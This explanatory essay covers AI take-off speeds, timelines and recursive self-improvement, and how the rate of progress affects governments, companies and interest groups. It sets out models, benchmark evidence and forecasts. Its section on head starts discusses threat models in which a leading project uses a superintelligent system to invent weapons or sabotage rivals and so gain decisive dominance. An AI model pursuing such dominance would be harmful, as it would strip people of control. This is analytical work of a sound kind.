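# How the rate of AI progress changes the strategy of states, companies and interest groups

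## What the rate of AI progress means and whom it affects

The rate of AI progress is how much the capability of AI systems rises per unit of time. Stating a rate requires choosing a measure of capability, such as a test score, the length of task a system can finish without help, or the share of paid work it could take over. Progress in the same systems can look fast on one measure and slow on another.

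Strategy depends on the rate of AI progress because nearly everyone who deals with AI needs time to act. A government has to draft a law before it can enforce it. A company has to test a model before it knows whether the model is safe to sell, and workers have to organise before they can bargain over AI. If the technology changes a lot in the meantime, some of these efforts stop being worthwhile and others become urgent.

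The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question its present form in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked how long it would take to get from a machine of roughly human general intelligence to one that is radically superintelligent. He called this transition the take-off and defined a slow one as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, the speed matters because it affects which responses are feasible. In the book's next chapter, Bostrom asks whether a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological advantage large enough to let one actor dominate all others.

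Before Bostrom's book appeared, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had already argued at length over whether a fast take-off was plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that debate and how, in 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano took up some of Hanson's case for gradual change and added to it. Bostrom's book brought the worry about a fast take-off to a much larger public and, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI.

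### Five quantities that debates run together

A timeline is the time from now until AI reaches a stated level. People often choose artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as able as a person across most mental work, but they differ over how much that demands. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra observes that forecasters with the shortest timelines tend to use a less demanding definition of AGI. That also makes them overstate how long the next stage will last, because they count from an earlier point.

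Take-off is that next stage, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a take-off fast if it lasts days to months and slow if it lasts years or decades, so a three-year take-off, which Bostrom would call "moderate", counts as slow. The choice of start and end points matters as much as these bands. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson (2023) measured from AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that could do all of them. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he gave about even odds that this would take less than three years. When he measured from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research alone, the odds fell to about 30%. The odds differ because he expects AI research to automate ahead of the wider economy, so the automation of research is already well along when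 the economy-wide measurement begins.

A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. People quote leads in months, which doesn't show how large the gap in capability is. Cotra gives the example of a six-month lead in AI becoming a lead of centuries in weapons technology, which could happen only if the take-off were very fast.

Adoption is the spread of a technology through the economy, the armed forces and public administration, and it can lag far behind capability. A slide deck, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, separates how quickly AI improves around human level from how quickly its impact on the world grows. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"*, Yudkowsky wrote that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and the rest was "bureaucratic time rather than technology time", so an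 AI that cut the design to an hour would benefit the public very little. Rapid progress may even slow adoption. One reader of the forum post *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* pointed out that a company has little reason to build products around a model it expects to replace shortly.

Finally, actors base their strategies on the rate of progress they expect, which may differ greatly from the actual rate. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) starts from the premise that different strategies make sense depending on whether AGI is near or distant. Forecasts also change. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) describes tentative plans to revise estimates of timelines and take-off speeds every quarter. Two governments looking at the same technology can therefore choose opposite policies because their forecasts differ, and either can change course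 when its forecast changes, even if the technology stays the same.

### Two paths to the same date

An invented example shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose a capability index stands at 40 today and reaches 100, a level far beyond human ability, in 60 months. On the steady path, the index rises by one point a month. On the late path, it rises by a quarter of a point a month for 56 months, reaching 54, and then gains 46 points in the last four months. Suppose also that at level 60 AI first does something alarming enough to make legislators act, and that they need 24 months from then to bring a law into force.

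| | Steady path | Late path |
|---|---|---|
| Level after 30 months | 70 | 47.5 |
| Level after 50 months | 90 | 52.5 |
| Alarm at level 60 | month 20 | middle of month 57 |
| Time left before level 100 | 40 months | about 3.5 months |
| Law takes effect | month 44, at level 84 | more than 20 months after level 100 |

Level 100 arrives after 60 months in both columns, so the arrival date alone is not enough to tell whether the law will come in time. Between the alarm and level 100, a company that needs three months to test and correct a model could do so 13 times on the steady path but only once on the late path.

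The two paths differ in other ways too. When the leader reaches level 100, a rival three months behind is at 97 on the steady path and 65.5 on the late one, where the capability gap is therefore more than ten times as large. Businesses that want to adopt a level-60 system have over three years to learn to use it on the steady path, but only a few months on the late one. Forecasters fare worst on the late path. Ten months before it reaches level 100, an analyst who extended the trend of the previous four years would predict that level 100 was almost 16 years away.

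The example is skewed in one respect because it assumes that nobody can prepare before the alarm. Legislators who took the possibility of a late surge seriously could draft their law at level 50 and hold it ready, but they would have to rely on a forecast that little evidence yet supported.

### Why a slow take-off can be fast, and can come early

In this debate, a "slow" take-off is slow only compared with an extremely fast one. Christiano calls a take-off slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, the starting point in Christiano's account, doubling takes more than two decades. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, reports that he compares a slow take-off to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Progress can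 also be both smooth and steep. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* likens such progress to the steep face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps from one millimetre to the next.

Cotra describes the slow view in terms of physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. On this view, AI cannot speed up its own development very much until machines also automate the production of the chips and equipment it runs on. The acceleration is then more gradual and people outside the industry can see it coming, but it still takes the world from automated science to something unrecognisable in a matter of years. She suspects that many people who worry little about AI instead expect AGI soon and then no take-off at all.

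The word "slow" also misleads people about dates. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, LessWrong contributor Raemon complains that newcomers, including policymakers, will think a "slow" take-off means one that happens late. He weakly expects that a smooth take-off would on average finish sooner than a sudden one, because developers would be using AI for AI research throughout.

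*Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* gives the reasoning. If reaching AGI requires a fixed amount of research, and better AI makes each month of research more productive, then the total research done is, very loosely, the area under the capability curve. With the invented index, and with research speed proportional to its level, the late path accumulates 2,940 units over its 60 months (an average level of 47 for 56 months, then 77 for four). A straight climb from 40 to 100 averages 70 and reaches the same total in 42 months, a year and a half sooner. It still leaves 28 months between the alarm at level 60 and the arrival at level 100. In Davidson's much more detailed model, counting the work of systems short of AGI also shortens the timeline.

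The conclusion depends on what one holds fixed, as readers of the post objected. One reader fixed the date at which AI gets halfway to AGI, instead of the difficulty of AGI. The second half then takes longer on the gradual path, early AI assistance makes up for only part of the delay, and AGI comes later than on the sudden path. Another reader noted that extra money and staff do not bring AGI forward if investment has already reached the point where more would not help. Cotra thinks that slower take-off probably goes with a longer timeline.

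These positions conflict less than they seem to. For a given difficulty of building advanced AI, earlier help from AI brings its arrival forward. But nobody knows how difficult it is, and if each further improvement is hard to get, advanced AI will both arrive later and improve more slowly. Yudkowsky made a related point when he called it disingenuous to describe slow take-off as a larger impact "sooner". He said that most people who expect a slow take-off also expect the big effects to come later, counting from today. A forecast of take-off speed therefore does not give a date, and anyone planning around AI needs an estimate of both.

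A take-off that starts early might also be slower, because unused chips would have less time to accumulate. CeSIA describes a "hardware overhang", in which the world already has enough chips to run many powerful systems and lacks only the software, so capability can jump when the software arrives. CeSIA also reports the counterargument that manufacturers will make fewer chips if nobody is buying them.

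### Who has to respond, and how quickly they can

Companies can act fastest. The most important here are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They want revenue and a leading position, and many of their staff and founders also want to avoid a catastrophe. A frontier developer can release a new model within months of the last one and can change its plans in a single board meeting. Its large investments take longer to adjust, since a data centre takes a year or more to build.

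States want security, economic growth and control over what happens on their territory. How quickly they act depends on which part of the state has to act. A president can sign an executive order in an afternoon. A bill lapses if the US Congress does not pass it by the end of its two-year term, and its sponsors have to start again. The EU's AI Act took 40 months from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024, which is as long as the entire warning time on the steady path above. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a rapid take-off would force decisions far faster than human institutions are built to make them.

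Interest groups are people who organise to influence policy or companies: unions, trade associations, campaigners, investors and groups of employees. A union wants to protect jobs and pay, a trade association wants its members to be free to sell their products, and a safety campaign may want development to stop. These groups also differ in how quickly they can act. A trade association with paid lobbyists can respond to a bill the week it appears, whereas a union has to recruit members and win their support, and one with a contract already in force may wait years for the next round of bargaining. A campaign has to find allies before politicians take notice, but it can succeed if it has enough time. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* lists human gene editing, nuclear power and genetically modified crops in Europe among the technologies whose progress slowed after the public grew worried, and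 suggests that progress in AI could slow too if its timeline or take-off is somewhat longer.

The rate of AI progress changes what states, companies and interest groups can realistically achieve and how they act towards one another. It affects how long a head start lasts and how much it is worth, and therefore whether rivals race, meaning that they develop AI faster than they would jointly choose if they could make binding agreements. It also affects how much safety work gets done before the next model arrives, and how much companies will risk on data centres without knowing how soon they will pay off. A state that expects a rival to pull far ahead may act before that happens. Within a country, speed shifts power between governments and the companies they are trying to oversee, and between groups that can mobilise in a week and groups that need years. Companies and governments can also try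 to change the rate itself, for instance by pacing, which means developing more slowly than they could so that safety work can keep up.

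## Arguments for a fast and for a slow take-off

The main argument for a fast take-off is that AI will speed up its own development. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" for this process, in which AI develops better AI, which then does the research faster.

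In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) think an intelligence explosion is less certain than Good did. In their models, progress can fade even after AI takes over all AI research. Good's conclusion holds only if AI can do the research, extra research labour makes AI better, and AI gets better at finding improvements at least as fast as they get harder to find.

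### The feedback loop as an equation

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In their version, A stands for algorithmic efficiency. When A doubles, developers need half as much computing power, or "compute", to train a model of a given ability. L stands for the amount of research labour. Efficiency then improves at the rate

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

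The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At lower values, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, a research staff of constant size achieves a smaller percentage improvement each year as A rises.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it, and that the amount of AI labour is proportional to A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers or better ones. Putting A in place of L and dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, apart from a constant:

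(dA/dt) / A = A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if β is larger. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 0.2 and every doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 15%. With the values swapped, the exponent is −0.2 and every doubling lowers the growth rate by about 13%. The table shows how many years it takes to reach various multiples of the starting efficiency if growth begins at 100% a year, compounded continuously.

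| Efficiency relative to the start | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 years | 2.3 years | 2.9 years |
| 100 times | 3.0 years | 4.6 years | 7.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 3.7 years | 6.9 years | 14.9 years |
| 10,000 times | 4.2 years | 9.2 years | 26.5 years |

When λ is larger than β, each tenfold gain takes about 63% as long as the one before. The times add up to five years, when the formula gives infinite efficiency, though some physical limit would end the growth before then. When β is larger, progress never stops, but the fourth tenfold gain alone takes almost 12 years.

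These cases are hard to tell apart early on. After one year, efficiency has risen by a factor of 3.1 in the accelerating case and 2.5 in the fading one. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of real algorithmic progress that range from about 1.5 to 10 times a year, so measurement error would hide a difference that small.

### Can AI do the research?

Anthropic's Claude models write 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding agent, Claude Code, according to company figures cited in *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind those two percentages.

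Neither figure shows that the research got better, but another Anthropic test, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, comes closer. It compared research decisions made by AI models and by human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Researchers elsewhere are also using AI tools much more. An OpenAI chart that the programmer Willison (2026) posted on his blog shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August.

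AI does much worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made models better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. They find it hard to train models this way to choose a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

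A few tasks that are hard to automate can limit the gains from automating the rest. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system made up of two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each process accounts for half the cost, making one ten times cheaper makes the whole system 1.8 times as efficient. Eliminating that process would only double the efficiency. They therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress surges and then stalls until AI can also improve the other process.

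Davidson's guesses for research as a whole are in the same range. He thought that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make it about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% about 1.8 times as fast. But a bottleneck can also make the acceleration abrupt near the end. If the time that research takes depends only on the tasks left to people, automating 90% of the work makes research ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. So the bottleneck objection is a strong argument that acceleration will start slowly, but it does little to rule out a fast finish unless some tasks stay beyond AI for good.

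### Does more research labour make AI better?

An AI researcher with a good idea still has to train models to find out whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If the need for experiments limits progress, a million extra AI researchers would mostly be waiting for chips.

Nobody knows how far labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate this in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of the two, but their findings were inconclusive. A company could learn more by giving its teams random amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute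 and with both.

Compute may also limit the gains from better algorithms. Researchers estimated that algorithmic progress ran at about 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest, so some improvements help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality (A). Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more compute. A more hopeful explanation of the estimates is that researchers may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because their companies kept scaling up, and they might find other kinds if compute stopped growing.

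### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. AI has followed the same pattern so far, with companies adding large numbers of staff and chips. Recursive self-improvement can sustain itself only if better AI adds research effort at least as quickly as the problems get harder.

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether better AI speeds up AI research enough for the feedback to sustain itself. They track ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven ECI points, and that efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. This suggests that tripling efficiency takes about three times the research inputs. For the feedback not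 to fade, seven extra points must therefore make a company's research about three times as productive, which is a gain of about 15% per point.

The paper's estimate of the actual gain is about 9% per point. It is based on Anthropic's engineers reporting that Claude made them four times as productive, while the company's models had gained 16 points since it launched Claude Code in February 2025. At that rate, a seven-point gain would less than double research productivity. The fourfold figure is also very likely too high, according to the paper, because the engineers were judging their own work.

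This result could easily change. The 9% is an average over the whole period, and according to the paper, the gain per point is probably rising. If the entire gain had come with the last eight of the 16 points, the average for those points would be over 17%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate in the paper is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7% under the same formula, below even the average gain. But research inputs have probably also grown faster recently, which pushes the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

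The calibration omits economic feedback loops, in which a company with better models earns more, buys more chips and trains better models again. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) included these loops in a simple simulation. When software research was fully automated and other sectors were 5% automated, growth in the simulation became infinite within six years. Cunningham and colleagues omitted the loops partly because they work more slowly. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the researchers from that group wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

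### A sudden jump or a steep climb

The equation treats ability as a single quantity that rises smoothly, whereas Yudkowsky expects thresholds. He compares them, for example, to the critical point of a nuclear pile, below which a reaction dies away and above which it grows exponentially. The same thing happens in the equation when λ rises from slightly below β to slightly above it, so a gradual change in the technology can completely change its behaviour.

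He also appeals to human evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and otherwise similar, yet only humans have built an industrial civilisation. If AI is like this, a modest increase in scale could take developers from a system of little economic importance to one that outclasses people. Davidson calculated that, with today's methods, tripling the size of a model and increasing its training data to match takes about ten times as much compute, which companies could manage in a year or two.

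Christiano replied in 2018 that evolution did not select chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas companies try to make AI useful at every stage. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the economy, somebody will have built a slightly worse one that already earns a lot of money. He expects large economic effects before the steepest part of the take-off, with many competing firms adopting each improvement as soon as it is profitable.

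AI revenue provides a rough test of whether take-off will be sudden or gradual. Suppose someone who expects a sudden jump thinks it equally likely to come during each of the six tenfold increases in annual AI revenue from $10 million to $10 trillion. General-purpose AI systems probably earned about $1 billion in 2023, so by then a third of the chances for a jump had passed without one, and the evidence favoured gradual growth by 3 to 2. If revenue reached $100 billion without a jump, the evidence would favour gradual growth by 3 to 1. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, or 15-fold over the two years. In early 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of eightfold.

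Some people who expect a jump reject this test because they don't think today's language models are early versions of AGI. They expect these models to level off as assistants to skilled people. The jump would come from a different kind of system that can keep inventing new concepts and building on them without going astray, perhaps within two years of researchers learning how to build it. On this view, chatbot revenue is very weak evidence about whether a jump will happen. But the argument also requires that chatbots not transform the economy themselves, which becomes harder to believe with each tenfold increase in revenue.

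Davidson's model produces short take-offs without any sudden jumps. His best guess was that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as an AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. He expected it to grow at least fivefold a year during the take-off, and possibly a hundredfold, so a 10,000-fold increase would take almost six years at the lower rate and two at the higher. In his simulations, AI's help with research made the take-off about 2.5 times shorter.

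These numbers are guesses, as Davidson said. He gave a probability of about 10% to a take-off shorter than three months, 50% to one shorter than three years, and about 20% to one longer than ten years. The odds depend heavily on how hard AGI is to build. His central estimate was that it would take 10^36 computing operations with the algorithms of 2020. If it takes only about 10^31, his probability of a take-off shorter than three years rises to 70%, because companies have more room to speed up by buying a larger share of the world's chips.

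### Does adoption set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to use those products. Laboratories can invent quickly, but firms have to reorganise their work, staff have to learn new habits, and regulators and courts have to settle who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They add that some abilities improve only through real-world use. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, had to collect experience on public roads and could expand only as fast as safety allowed.

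There is evidence that AI's economic effects lag behind its capabilities. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Davidson also expected a lag. He thought the take-off would last about three years, but that the actual use of AI would take about ten to spread from 20% of tasks to more than 95%.

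But an AI company can use AI in its own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. It has few regulators to satisfy and strong reasons to hurry. It might even hold back products to use its chips for research, then release a far more capable system later. Cunningham and colleagues think the near future could bring this kind of narrow acceleration, with rapid gains in algorithms, software and mathematics and slow progress in messier fields. Slow adoption would then delay the economic effects without slowing the research much. It could still slow the research if companies lacked the revenue or patient investors to pay for more chips.

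### What the measurements show

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of the rate of progress. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from 2026, estimates that this horizon grows about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute.

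A tenfold gain in an AI model's time horizon can be much easier at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both count as a tenfold gain. *How to game the METR plot* criticises an earlier version of the test for having only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most, so that one or two lucky successes could raise a model's score considerably. Many of those tasks were in cybersecurity and machine learning, which companies deliberately train for.

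METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Even so, the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

Results from inside companies look much less dramatic. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's work with AI. At 80% reliability, the models could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for impossible or ambiguous requests. The benchmark trend implies tasks 33 to 41 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the fast forecasts had predicted.

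Part of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. If that explains a factor of ten, a factor of three or four remains unexplained. Messy work is the obvious candidate, and companies have to automate it if AI is to run their research.

The ECI has the advantage of combining many tests. Epoch AI found that progress on several metrics clearly accelerated around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, but warned that the acceleration might not extend to tasks that are hard to check. In September 2026 it reported that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam reports that each five-point rise has coincided with a doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% reliability. A rise of 14 points a year would therefore mean a doubling about every four months, which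 matches METR's own trend. However, both measures depend mostly on tasks with checkable answers, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

The most direct evidence on recursive self-improvement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and saw the scores of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and they guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a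 speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

There are good reasons to treat the figure with caution. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the increase. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, in which case the comparison would overstate the acceleration.

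Outsiders cannot settle these points, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that the details would show other companies how to go faster. Employees with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive in informal polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR regarded those answers as very weak evidence.

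Even if progress has doubled, recursive self-improvement may not be able to sustain itself, because a feedback loop too weak to do so still multiplies the progress that comes from people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that the loop has about 60% of the necessary strength. Every 1% of improvement then leads to a further 0.6%, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. A doubled pace is thus about what one would expect from a loop below the threshold. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in the following 12 months, but it had changed its mind about them several times during the assessment and was not confident.

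### What forecasters expect and what would prove them wrong

Forecasters who look at these trends disagree by decades. The AI Futures Project, the group behind Kokotajlo's quarterly updates, described a fast take-off in its scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025 and since revised. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a much slower forecast from a panel of experts and from superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events.

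| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, original *AI 2027* scenario | AI completes coding tasks that take people months by late 2026, and more than a year by the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI (its own target) | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | 60% chance that AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028 |
| METR's pilot study, August 2025 | 20% chance among experts, and 8% among superforecasters, that effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 |
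| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI in 2050 (median expert) or 2047 (median superforecaster), if it arrives before 2100 |

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas the early dates concern coding and AI research. But definitions don't explain all of it. Anyone who expects automated AI research in 2028 and AGI in 2047 is predicting a slow take-off, because they must believe that some bottleneck will last for almost two decades after machines take over the research.

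If shortages of power or capital slowed the growth of compute and models kept improving at the old pace, better algorithms would have to be the reason, and the case for a fast take-off would be much stronger. If progress slowed in proportion, the objection that experiments need compute would have been right. Companies could provide evidence sooner by publishing experiments, instead of surveys, that measure how much each new model raises their research teams' output. On Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, a gain that stayed above 15% per ECI point would mean that AI progress had begun to sustain itself.

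Tasks without checkable answers matter as much. If METR's staff start using evaluations that AI designed, and the 16-minute tasks at OpenAI become day-long ones within a couple of years, it will be hard to argue that judgment is a lasting bottleneck. If benchmark scores keep rising but neither of these changes much, Naam's criticism will have held up.

Economic data could also help tell the views apart. Christiano predicts that AI revenue will grow into the trillions of dollars before the steepest progress begins, while Narayanan and Kapoor predict that output will lag far behind capability for decades. Yudkowsky's view is the hardest to test in advance, because a sudden jump could follow almost any amount of gradual growth. Evidence against a jump can build up year by year, but only the jump itself would be decisive evidence for one, and by then it would be too late to prepare.

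## When a head start lasts

Estimates often put China's best AI models about seven months behind America's. How big a difference that makes depends on how much AI improves in seven months. Suppose that capability doubles at a steady pace on some measure, and that the follower always stands where the leader stood seven months earlier. Dividing the leader's score by the follower's then gives

ratio = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

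| Capability doubles every | Ratio with a seven-month lead | Lead needed for a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 | 40 months |
| 4 months | 3.4 | 13 months |
| 1 month | 128 | 3.3 months |

METR's time horizon currently doubles about every four months, so the middle row roughly matches the current pace. The last row would require a fast take-off.

How much power a lead in capability gives depends partly on the task. A model with 3.4 times the time horizon can finish tasks 3.4 times as long. That makes little difference to an army if both sides' models can already do the job it needs, but it could be decisive if only the leader's model can break into a well-defended network. Power also depends on how many copies of a model each side can run and what it can connect them to. The apparent size of a lead depends on the scale used to measure it. Epoch AI's capabilities index rises by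 about 14 points a year instead of doubling, so a seven-month lead is worth about 8 points at any level. Because the index has an arbitrary zero, the 5% difference between scores of 160 and 152 is meaningless.

### From a lead to dominance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the length of the lead with the length of the take-off. If the take-off lasts two weeks and the closest rival is three months behind, the leader finishes more than two months before the rival starts. The leader could then use a superintelligent system to invent weapons or sabotage other projects, with no comparable rival to stop it. If the take-off lasts five years, the same rival starts when the leader is only 5% of the way through. Bostrom therefore expected a fast take-off to favour a single winner with a decisive strategic advantage, and a slow one to leave several competitors.

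Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a slow take-off could also produce a single winner. He put the chance that one AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, even if take-off were slow in the way Christiano described. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. The iron-hulled steamships of 1860, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, as Christiano expected, the equivalent of a 30-year lead is between about four months and three years. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

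Kokotajlo argued that a project can be ahead without out-innovating the rest of the world. Every project can use the innovations that others publish, plus the ones it keeps secret, so the project with the most secret innovations is ahead even if its rivals together discover far more. In his sketch of how this might happen, he mistakenly equated a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress, but six months at 10 to 100 times the speed is only 5 to 50 years. At the lower speeds, that is well short of the 30 years he needed.

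He later withdrew the argument for a different reason. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 90 secret ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 ideas a year, the rival needs three years to catch up. If AI lets everyone find ideas ten times as fast, the rival catches up in less than four months, and the leader would need 900 such ideas to stay three years ahead.

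This matters for the table above, which assumes a seven-month lead at every speed. Suppose the pace rises from one doubling a year to three. If the whole gain comes from methods everyone can use at once, the follower stays about 0.6 doublings behind, so its lag falls to a little over two months and the ratio stays at 1.5. If each developer has to make the gain for itself, the follower makes it seven months after the leader, and the ratio rises to 3.4. If only the leader speeds up, both the lag and the ratio grow. This could happen if one company achieved recursive self-improvement, at least until others learned how to do it.

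Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely than in earlier accelerations, because leaks and espionage may not speed up as much as research. He guessed that a company would have enough of an advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a take-off lasting several years. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead and win a war, but not that a company could.

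### What a leader can keep to itself

Kokotajlo expected the leading developers to "go quiet" and live on investors' money while they kept their discoveries to themselves. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. But he noted that Britain had tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading abroad.

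So far, AI methods have spread more like the machinery than the bomb. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team with little public information to go on came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies also built reasoning models after OpenAI released the first one. Knowing that the method worked, they could invest in it with much less risk.

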